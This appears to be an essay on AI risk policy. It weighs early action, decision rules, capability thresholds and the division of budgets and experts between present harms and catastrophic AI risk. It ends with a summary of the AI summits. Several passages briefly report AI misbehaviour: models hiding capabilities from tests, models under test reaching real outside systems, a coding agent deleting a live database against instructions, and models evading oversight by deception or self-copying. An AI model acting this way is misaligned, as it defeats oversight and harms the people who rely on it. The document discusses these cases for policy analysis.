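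People often call an AI catastrophe a "low-probability, high-impact" risk, but many researchers reject the claim that its probability is low. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, but MIT similarly says that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. LeCun's figure, or LEAP's 0.08% by 2030, is low in the ordinary sense. Because experts disagree this much, "unmeasured" describes the risk more accurately than "low".

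### The evidence dilemma

A government that waits for better evidence faces the evidence dilemma, because AI develops faster than the evidence accumulates. The United Nations panel gives several reasons for the delay. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a published test during training. Models also score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so those tests can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Hardly any good methods exist for assessing AI agents.

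Three measures can partly remedy this. Evaluators can replace fixed questions with realistic tasks, though these cost more to build and few organisations have paid for them. Researchers can study a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, if the developer gives them enough access. Companies can monitor how people use a model after release, unless its weights are public. The panel concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". That seems fair for dangers that grow gradually and appear first in a laboratory, but it is less reassuring about dangers that first appear outside one.

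Acting early on little evidence also has risks. A government may spend heavily on the wrong danger, or block a useful product and lose the public support it will need later. It therefore has to compare the risks of acting now with the risks of waiting for a warning.

### A simple model of early action

Suppose a protective measure costs C. The danger is real with probability p and, if real, would cause a loss of L. The measure prevents a share e of that loss. A government that waits receives a usable warning in time with probability w, and can then adopt the measure at the same cost and with the same effect. For now, assume there are no false alarms.

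The expected cost of each choice is:

- **Act early:** C + p(1 − e)L. The government pays for the measure whatever happens, and suffers the part of the loss that the measure can't prevent.
- **Wait:** p[w(C + (1 − e)L) + (1 − w)L]. If the danger is real and a warning comes, the government pays for the measure and suffers the reduced loss. If no warning comes, it suffers the whole loss.

Acting early is cheaper when the first expression is smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

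C(1 − pw) < pe(1 − w)L

The left side is the money a government can expect to save by waiting. The right side is the extra damage it can expect because the warning may not come.

Suppose a danger has a 1% probability (p) and would cause a loss of $1,000 billion, and a measure would prevent half of that loss. If the chance of a timely warning (w) is 60%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $1,000 billion, or $2 billion. Dividing by 1 − pw, which is 0.994, barely changes this, so early action is worth up to about $2 billion. If the chance of a warning is 90%, early action is worth only up to about $0.5 billion. The table gives this maximum for other values of p and w.

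| Probability that the danger is real | No warning possible | 60% chance of warning | 90% chance of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.05 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | $21 billion | $5.5 billion |

A government can use the model without knowing p by working out how high p must be to justify a given measure. With a 60% chance of warning, a $100 million measure pays for itself if p is above about 0.05%. Even LEAP's slow-progress estimate for 2030 is higher than that, and that estimate is for a disaster far larger than $1,000 billion. A $10 billion measure requires a p of nearly 5%, and some experts would accept a probability that high while others would not. Disagreement about p therefore matters much more for expensive measures than for cheap ones.

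Better warning is valuable in its own right. Suppose the measure costs $3 billion, too much to justify acting early when the chance of warning is 60%, so the government waits, at an expected cost of about $7 billion. If better tests and incident reporting raise the chance of warning to 90%, that cost falls to about $5.5 billion. The improvement is therefore worth up to $1.5 billion, even if the measure is never needed. A warning also helps every country that receives it, which gives countries a reason to share the cost of the tests and reporting.

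False alarms make early action look better, because a government that waits will sometimes pay for the measure when there is no danger. If an alarm sounds 20% of the time when the danger is not real, early action in the 60% case is worth about $2.5 billion instead of $2 billion. About 97% of alarms would then be false, but responding to one would still be worthwhile for any measure costing less than about $15 billion, because an alarm raises the probability of real danger from 1% to about 3%. After several false alarms, however, ministers may ignore the next one, and a warning that nobody acts on is not usable. If this lowered w from 60% to 40%, early action would be worth nearly $3.8 billion.

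The assumption most likely to be wrong is that a late measure works as well as an early one. Training inspectors takes years, so a government that starts after the warning may get much less protection for the same money. This is a reason to act early on anything that is slow to build. But if a government doesn't yet know whether a measure works, it has a reason to wait, because it may find out before spending the money.

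The chance of a timely warning is also a matter of opinion. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that AI would ever kill 10% of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to make governments introduce protections first. The LEAP panel thought a smaller disaster was more likely than not by 2050. But such a disaster might come after the larger one, or be of a different kind. Governments would learn little about engineered viruses from a power grid failure, for example.

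### Three ways to decide

The model ranks choices by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Officials reason the same way when they compare programmes by cost per life saved. The main objection is that nobody knows the probability. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so LEAP's estimates for 2030 imply an expected 640,000 deaths if AI progress is slow and 8 million if it is rapid. Either number is large enough to justify action, but the two could justify very different budgets. Ranking by expected loss also lets a speculative disaster outweigh everything else if the imagined damage is large enough.

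Under a precautionary approach, governments give priority to avoiding the worst outcome, even without proof that it is likely. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a strict example, which would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². They chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The main objection is that precautions can do serious harm too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Someone who fears authoritarian rule most could therefore oppose the treaty on precautionary grounds.

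A third approach is to choose a plan that does tolerably well across many possible futures. One way is to calculate each plan's regret in each future, meaning how much more it costs than the best plan for that future, and to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The invented figures below combine the costs of the plan and the damage, in billions of dollars.

| Plan | AI proves manageable | One serious accident | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
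|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Test models and prepare emergency powers | 5 | 40 | 600 | 200 |
| Halt frontier development | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

A government following strict precaution would choose the halt, because its worst outcome is the least bad. One that wanted to minimise regret would choose testing and preparation. One that wanted to minimise expected loss could choose any of the three, depending on the probabilities. Waiting has the lowest expected loss if the chance of an accident is 1% and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. Testing and preparation has the lowest at 10% and 1%, and the halt has the lowest at 10% and 70%.

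The third approach needs no probabilities, which suits governments that can't agree on them. But its answer depends on which futures the planners include and how bad they assume those futures would be. If a catastrophe costs ten times as much under the first two plans, the largest regret from testing and preparation rises to $5,600 billion and the halt becomes the preferred plan. It is also hard to say what doing "tolerably well" would mean in the case of human extinction. Even so, this approach seems the most useful of the three for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. It can't settle whether to halt frontier development, because that depends on how likely and how bad the worst case is.

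### Capability thresholds

Governments can also decide now what they will do later. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards or limits apply. (An international red line, by contrast, forbids a behaviour or use altogether.) A threshold for biological weapons might work like this:

1. Officials name the dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen.
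2. Evaluators design a test and decide which result will count as reaching the threshold.
3. The government or developer commits to a response, such as tighter security, restricted access or a delayed release.
4. Evaluators test each new model, and the response begins when one reaches the threshold.

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can often accept the same plan if its costly response starts only when agreed warning signs appear. Those who think the danger is remote expect that the response will never start, while those who think it is close expect protection soon. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a question drawn up for a conference in Singapore, recommends setting warning signs and thresholds in advance so that governments don't wait until problems are dire to react. Its suggested indicators include computing power, job losses, lawsuits,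 and the spread of impersonation and cyberattacks, as well as tests of dangerous abilities. Several of these are present harms, so a country that records them well would also get better warning of worse ones.

A threshold gives no protection if the test misses the danger. In the model, a warning is usable only if the dangerous ability appears in a test before it causes harm, the evaluators recognise it, and the government acts in time. If the chances of these are 90%, 80% and 80%, the chance of a usable warning is about 58%. If AI models have learned to recognise tests and hide what they can do, and this cuts the evaluators' chance from 80% to 40%, the chance of a usable warning falls to 29%. The value of acting early in the example then rises from about $2.1 billion to $3.6 billion. A government that trusts its thresholds too much will therefore spend too little on early protection.

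The United Nations panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed thresholds the developers set themselves. There is no standard test and no outside verification, so a company under commercial pressure could raise a threshold as its model approached it. Independent testers would help, as would a safety margin, so that the response starts well before the dangerous level. A limit on computing power, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, doesn't depend on a model's behaviour in a test, but it is cruder because better algorithms will make models trained below the limit more capable over time.

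Governments must also be willing to act when a model reaches the threshold. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The models had already been released, so the order did not meet the forecasters' definition. It shows that a government can act quickly against a frontier developer, but thresholds are meant to trigger action before release.

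### Sorting risks by urgency and consequences

Thresholds suit dangers that evaluators can test for. Qiao and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in a November 2026 study for the World Internet Conference. The scheme covers both present harms and catastrophic risks, requires no probabilities, and sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often the harm already occurs, how fast it can spread and how little time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

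The study's three leaders work at Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference, and the contributors included the AI developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and experts from Europe, Africa and Latin America. The text does not represent any country's official position. Its mixed authorship makes it a plausible starting point for talks between rival governments, although the companies that helped write it have a stake in how strict the responses are.

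The scheme has four responses, and four cases from the same study illustrate them:

| Situation | Response | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with fairly local effects | Contain the harm quickly, warn people and help victims | Criminals used synthetic voices to pose as technical support staff and trick people into paying fees or installing malicious software |
| Slow to build, with potentially wide effects | Monitor over the long term and adjust early | Employment among South Koreans aged 15–29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI |
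| Urgent, with effects that could be wide and hard to reverse | Test before release, set thresholds, and keep the means to take over or shut down | Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems |
| Less urgent, with local effects that people can correct | Manage routinely and review periodically | An AI coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025, although the user had asked it to pause changes |

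The voice fraud is the easiest to classify, because each theft is limited but criminals can repeat the method immediately. The Korean figures warrant monitoring because the Bank of Korea, which produced them, could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. The models that left their test environments did limited damage, and they belong with the most serious risks only because a more capable model that did the same might be impossible to recall.

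The deleted database is a borderline case. The loss was urgent for the company, but the fix suits routine management, because it was ordinary engineering. The platform separated the databases that developers experiment on from those that businesses rely on. If thousands of companies gave similar agents the same access, one fault could hit many of them at once, and the case would move to a more serious group. Qiao and colleagues expect cases to move between groups, and recommend reviewing the priorities regularly as AI spreads and safeguards improve.

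The scheme has no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences. Governments with different views of the probabilities can therefore use the same scheme, but two governments could also reasonably put the same case in different groups. Because the scheme leaves out probability, a catastrophe with a one-in-ten chance can receive the same kind of response as one with a one-in-ten-thousand chance. A government could classify all four cases correctly and still not know how much money or how many engineers to give each one.

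## How should money and expertise be divided between present harms and catastrophic risks?

Congress has given the US AI safety institute about $10 million a year for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop. The institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It is a small part of NIST's AI research, for which Congress provided $55 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A government loan raises the institute's funds to about $15 million a year for two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

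In June 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for a federal AI security centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the proposal and conceded that nobody could yet say how much the centre needs (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

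Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). DSIT reports that the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. The European Union's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

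None of these totals can be split cleanly between present harms and catastrophic risks. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) puts cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and the study of Chinese models under one heading. A test of whether a model can break into computers is relevant both to this year's ransomware and to a future attack on a power grid. The European Commission lists six units in its AI Office, and they promote AI as well as regulate it. Britain's October package included £165 million for biosecurity, which would also help against natural outbreaks, and £130 million for cyber defence. Any ratio between spending on the two aims therefore depends on how one classifies such items.

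Budgets for police, consumer protection and network security also pay for work on present harms, though they aren't labelled as AI spending. MeriTalk reports that the White House proposed cutting $707 million from the American cyber defence agency for 2027, after the agency's staff had already shrunk by nearly 1,000 since January 2025. If the government closed its AI safety centre and gave the agency the $10 million, it would offset about 1.4% of that cut.

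Both aims receive little money compared with what goes into building and using AI. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, and the US government has pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Shulman and Thornley estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the world spends under $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic AI risk. That estimate now looks too low, since Britain's institute alone spends most of that amount. The Alignment Project, an international research fund that the institute runs, has a further £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

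### Comparing the last dollar

Economists divide a budget by comparing how much good the last dollar does in each use. If the last dollar spent on catastrophic risk does more good than the last dollar spent on present harms, a government should move money towards catastrophic risk until the two do equal good. If it does less, the government should move money the other way. This rule works because the best projects usually come first, so each additional dollar does less good. A government can therefore think catastrophe far worse than fraud and still spend most of its money on preventing fraud, if the cheap ways to reduce catastrophic risk run out quickly.

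Suppose, using invented figures, that a country of 50 million people faces a 0.1% chance each year of an event that would kill 10% of them:

1. The event would kill 5 million people, so the expected toll is 5,000 deaths a year.
2. A programme costing $100 million a year lowers the chance by one hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%.
3. The programme saves 50 expected lives a year, at $2 million each.

Governments judge whether $2 million is a good price by comparing it with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. That is a little above the $11.8 million that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021, and it makes the programme worth $650 million a year. The programme breaks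 even if it saves about eight lives, which it does if the yearly chance of the event is above roughly 0.015%.

Now suppose the programme consists of tests that protect ten such countries at once. It saves 500 expected lives for the same $100 million, or $0.2 million per expected life. The table shows what happens if the country or group spends more and each additional $100 million is half as effective as the one before.

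| Additional $100 million | Lives saved in one country | Cost per life, counting one country | Cost per life, counting all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| Second | 25 | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| Third | 12.5 | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| Fourth | 6.25 | $16 million | $1.6 million |
| Seventh | 0.8 | $128 million | $12.8 million |
| Eighth | 0.4 | $256 million | $25.6 million |

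A country that counts only its own citizens' lives would stop spending at $300 million, because the next $100 million would cost it $16 million per life saved. Ten countries acting together would spend $700 million, or $70 million each, so each would be better protected for less than a quarter of what the lone country pays. Without an agreement, however, free-riding would keep the total at $300 million or less.

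### Comparing a measurable programme

The same country could spend $100 million on making its banks detect cloned voices and delay suspicious transfers. Suppose this prevents $300 million in fraud, and each further $100 million again does half as much good as the one before. If the government has $400 million for the two programmes, it should put the first $200 million into the catastrophe programme, where it does $975 million of good, and the next $100 million into the banks. The last $100 million would do about as much good in either programme, $163 million against catastrophe and $150 million against fraud.

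If the yearly chance of the event is 0.02% instead of 0.1%, the order changes. The banks should get $200 million and the catastrophe programme $100 million. The last $100 million should go to something else, because spending it on either programme would cost more than it returned.

The government can check its estimate for the banks by introducing the system at half of them and comparing losses after a year. It might find that the true figure was $200 million or $400 million. It can't test the catastrophe programme this way, because a country facing a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe already has about a 95% chance of getting through fifty years unharmed, and the programme raises that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Officials would never learn from the historical record whether the programme had worked. They can measure only intermediate results, such as how many deliberately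 planted flaws the testers find.

This difference probably biases budgets towards present harms, since a minister can cite a number to defend spending on them. It is also a good reason to prefer the banks when the two programmes look equally good, because the government can correct a mistake there, but it doesn't justify valuing the catastrophe programme at zero.

### How much economists would spend

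Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing AI risk for a period of about ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or does not, and the more people have spent, the lower the chance that it does. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

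s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, and he takes the risk to be 1%. The value of life is what the rest of a person's life is worth, measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8% of national income.

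The full model also limits what money can achieve. In the central case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and one full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the central case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
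|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly varied assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. Justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), which is about 31,000 times what the country gives its AI safety centre.

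In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount was zero. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness multiplied by the value of the lives at stake exceeds a fixed level, and in the central case the product is three times that level. If the risk were below about a third of 1%, with everything else unchanged, the best amount would be zero. Forecasters disagree about whether the risk is that low, so the model can justify either a national mobilisation or no spending, depending on which experts' figures are used.

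The result that optimal spending is zero is weaker evidence against small programmes than it seems, because Jones assumes that the first million dollars is hardly more effective per dollar than the next hundred billion. Real programmes probably don't work like this. A government's first evaluators may catch flaws that nobody else was looking for, while its ten-thousandth safety researcher may add very little. If so, a testing institute could be worth its cost even where optimal spending in Jones's model is zero, and spending 15.8% of GDP could be wasteful even where that is the model's optimum.

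Jones also points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He acknowledges that 4% may not have been the right amount. The example shows that a rich country will bear a cost that large, but people accepted it when the disease was already killing others around them.

### What governments could buy

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures instead of a share of GDP. They ask whether the US government should fund the whole list under the rules it already applies to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a stricter definition than most. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they combine a 10% risk from AI over the next century with 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. These figures imply that an average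 American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They estimate that their measures would cost under $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation is deliberately cautious:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so lowering its chance by 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
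2. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays the full cost now and the benefit comes only in ten years, the highest official discount rate, 7% a year, reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit is still more than 1.5 times the cost. If each life is valued at $11.8 million, the discount rate is 3%, and the reduction is 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. Neither calculation includes any value for future generations.

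The estimate that matters most is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, and it has the least support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar. On the cautious figures, the measures break even at about 0.06 percentage points, so the estimate doesn't have to be very wrong for the conclusion to fail. On their preferred figures, the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were much too high.

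The result is also weak evidence about AI on its own, because about $299 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The case for the pandemic measures doesn't need speculative estimates. COVID-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. No past AI disaster provides a similar figure. But the AI measures are also inexpensive, and on the paper's cautious figures they would need to lower the risk of global catastrophe by less than 0.002 percentage points to pay for themselves.

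Shulman and Thornley's conclusion about cooperation matches the ten-country example. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

Neither study recommends taking money from victims of present harms. Jones compares safety spending with private consumption, and Shulman and Thornley compare it with other public spending that saves lives. A government persuaded by either could raise a tax or cut a less effective programme elsewhere, without reducing its spending on fraud policing. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that train AI models. Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks compete directly only where a legislature has fixed the total budget for AI, or where both need the same people.

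### The proposal to spend a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, first circulated in 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) proposed that major technology companies and public funders spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The group, which included Chinese, American, Canadian and European researchers, estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

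The one-third target covers both aims. Its research topics include biased systems and the representation of different populations, along with deception, dangerous capabilities and defences against AI-enabled attacks. Bengio and colleagues write that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions. Including both aims made the proposal easier for both camps to accept, but a funder could meet the target while spending almost nothing on one of the aims.

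Safety has received less than a third of public AI research spending where the figures allow a rough check. Britain's main research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The AI Security Institute's original budget for the same period was £240 million, or 13% of the combined total. If the extra £120 million all falls within those years, the share rises to 18%. The true share could be higher, since some of the £1.6 billion may pay for safety research. The American centre's $10 million a year is far smaller than a $5 billion pledge for AI in science, although that pledge is not an annual budget.

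Companies have contributed to public projects. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory. Credits let researchers use a company's models for free, and they probably cost the company less than their face value. They also don't show what share of its own research budget a company spends on safety.

A fixed third would be hard to enforce. Much safety work also improves the product, so a company could reach the target by relabelling existing work as safety. Bengio and colleagues based the one-third figure on a judgement about the scale of the stakes rather than on what each additional dollar would achieve.

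### Objections to calculating

Many people distrust these calculations because somebody has to invent the probabilities. Shulman and Thornley answer that knowing a risk exceeds some low value is often enough to justify spending on it. That argument supports the $100 million programme, but not spending 10% of GDP.

Uncertainty about effectiveness is a harder problem. Experts have argued at length about the probability of catastrophe, but hardly anyone has evidence on how much a billion dollars would lower it. Jones lets the effectiveness of spending range from nothing to almost complete. This reflects the uncertainty, but his average depends heavily on the range he chose. The programme in the worked example would stop paying for itself if it were only six and a half times less effective than assumed. Governments can respond by funding several small approaches, checking intermediate results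 and expanding those that do well. A safety method that fails on today's models is unlikely to deserve more money, although one that works on them may still fail on later models.

Whether a tiny chance of a vast loss outweighs everything else in such a calculation depends on who counts. If only living people count, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion of them amounts to eight expected deaths. At $13 million each, removing the danger would be worth $104 million, which any large country could afford. If everyone who might ever live also counts, and there could be 10 million billion of them, the same chance amounts to 10 million expected lives lost, which would seem to justify almost any sacrifice.

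Shulman and Thornley reject the second approach as a basis for government policy. They argue that voters would not accept the taxes and cuts it requires, and that a democratic government has no right to impose them. In their view, a government should spend on future people only as much as today's citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Someone who thinks human extinction uniquely terrible will find this too little, but can still try to persuade other voters to support more.

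They also argue that the extra spending would achieve less than it seems, because safety measures partly duplicate each other. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the combined risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other lowers it by only another 0.25 points.

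### People already harmed

The objection from justice doesn't depend on these numbers. A woman whose classmates have circulated a fabricated sexual image of her has a claim on the police because someone wronged her, not because helping her is the cheapest way to produce a benefit. A government that told her the money would do more good in a virology laboratory might be right and still fail in its duty to her. The marginal rule is also biased against the poor. People with less money will pay less to avoid a risk, so a calculation based on willingness to pay gives their lives a lower value. Many of the countries with the weakest protection against AI harms are poor.

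Supporters of spending on catastrophic risks can fairly reply that the potential victims of a pandemic are also real people, most of them alive today, and that the poorest would have the least protection. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to Americans who are already alive. But this shows only that both groups have claims, and it doesn't remove the obligation to someone whom a crime has already injured.

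Cost-benefit analysis can include some of this concern. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Department of Justice has estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape, and used the result to justify rules against rape in prisons. A government could similarly estimate what people would pay to prevent sexual deepfakes, instead of counting only the victims' financial losses. The bias against the poor is simpler to correct, because countries that share a programme can agree to value every life equally, regardless of what each person could afford to pay.

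### Experts are scarcer than money

Money can't quickly produce people who know how to test a frontier model. The EU's AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities and has struggled to recruit for them, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its safety and compliance units had 71 people between them when Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that about 40 more posts would open in 2027. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the US centre has lost staff and has no permanent head. A larger budget wouldn't by itself fix that. Obernolte's bill even capped the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He offered an amendment to remove the cap, but withdrew that too.

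When a shortage of experts limits what a government can do, it should compare the good each programme does per month of expert time as well as per dollar, because the ranking can reverse. Suppose the catastrophe programme in the example needs 100 months of specialist engineering a year and does $650 million of good. The bank programme does $300 million of good and needs only ten months, because clerks and ordinary software do most of the work. The catastrophe programme does more than twice as much good per dollar, but the bank programme does $30 million of good per engineer-month, compared with $6.5 million for the catastrophe programme. An institute with only 100 engineer-months should therefore lend ten to the banks and use the other 90 for the catastrophe programme.

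That result depends on who does each job. Much of the work on present harms needs police officers, bank staff, counsellors and lawyers, whom a frontier testing institute doesn't employ. Governments can therefore often increase both kinds of work at once, and need to ration only the few specialists whom both require. If they pay for doctoral students and secondments now, they will have more of these specialists in several years, a benefit that a yearly calculation would miss.

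### Fixed shares, minimums and reallocation

A government that accepts the marginal rule still needs a procedure, because it can't recalculate everything whenever an expert changes her mind. The table uses the figures from the worked example to compare five ways of dividing $400 million. Each cell gives the total good done, in millions of dollars.

| Catastrophe programme / bank programme | If the yearly chance is 0.1% | If it is 0.02% |
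|---|---|---|
| $400 million / nothing | 1,219 | 244 |
| $300 million / $100 million | 1,438 | 528 |
| $200 million / $200 million | 1,425 | 645 |
| $100 million / $300 million | 1,175 | 655 |
| Nothing / $400 million | 563 | 563 |

An even split comes within 2% of the best division in both columns, even though the probability of catastrophe is five times higher in one than in the other. The serious mistake is to give one programme nothing, because the first $100 million in each use achieves much more than the fourth. An even split would waste more if one programme could absorb money without becoming less effective. The figures are invented, but where returns do diminish quickly, governments' disagreements about the probability of catastrophe matter less to how they should divide the money than they might think.

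A fixed share, such as the one-third proposal or an even split, is easy to explain and check. It also protects a programme from a minister who wants the money for something more popular. But it keeps paying for a programme that has stopped working, and it encourages relabelling other work to count towards the share. A share of AI research spending would also rise and fall with investment in the industry, even though a slump would not make existing models safer.

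Regular reallocation lets funders respond better to evidence. DSIT plans to manage its research money this way, moving funds from programmes that underspend or disappoint to those that do well. But a fraud programme can report its savings every year, while a catastrophe programme can report only that no catastrophe happened, so strict annual reviews might slowly move money away from the catastrophe programme. An alarming incident can move money the other way. Frequent changes also make recruitment harder, because few specialists will leave a company for a post that may last only a year.

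Minimum guarantees avoid the worst outcomes of both. The government gives each aim enough to keep a competent team and its most productive projects for several years, and reallocates only what is left. In the example, each programme would get $100 million, and the government would decide each year how to divide the other $200 million. Britain has done something close to this for its institute, planning £60 million a year to 2029–30 and adding money when ministers decided the threat had grown. The American centre has received a steady sum without additions.

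On the available evidence, minimums with regular reallocation seem the best of the three for a national budget. They let a government respect the claims of people already harmed without requiring anyone to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. The minimums are hard to set, because one that is too low pays for an office that can't test anything, and one that is too high is in effect a fixed share. A reasonable starting point is the cost of the smallest team that can do the whole job, such as testing a new frontier model before its release or investigating a major fraud network across borders. A small country that can't afford such a team would do better to pay for part of a shared one.

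## Why do countries put different risks first, and what have they agreed?

Governments will help pay for testing frontier AI only if they think the tests are worth the money, and many would rather have computers, training and access to the technology. That preference has become more influential over four AI summits.

### The summits since 2023

| Summit | Who signed the main texts | Words that set the agenda | Notable absences |
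|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries and the EU | "safety, innovation, and inclusivity" | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Over 50 countries and the European Commission | "inclusive and sustainable" | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund | "democratizing AI resources" | None |

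Britain brought the United States and China into the same agreement at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories saw potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called fairness, bias and privacy critically important, and welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. The agreement therefore covered all three concerns from the start, but its work programme, which included safety tests and a research network, addressed only the risks from the most capable models.

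In Seoul, ministers became more specific about catastrophic risk. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces their statement, which covers models that help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements.

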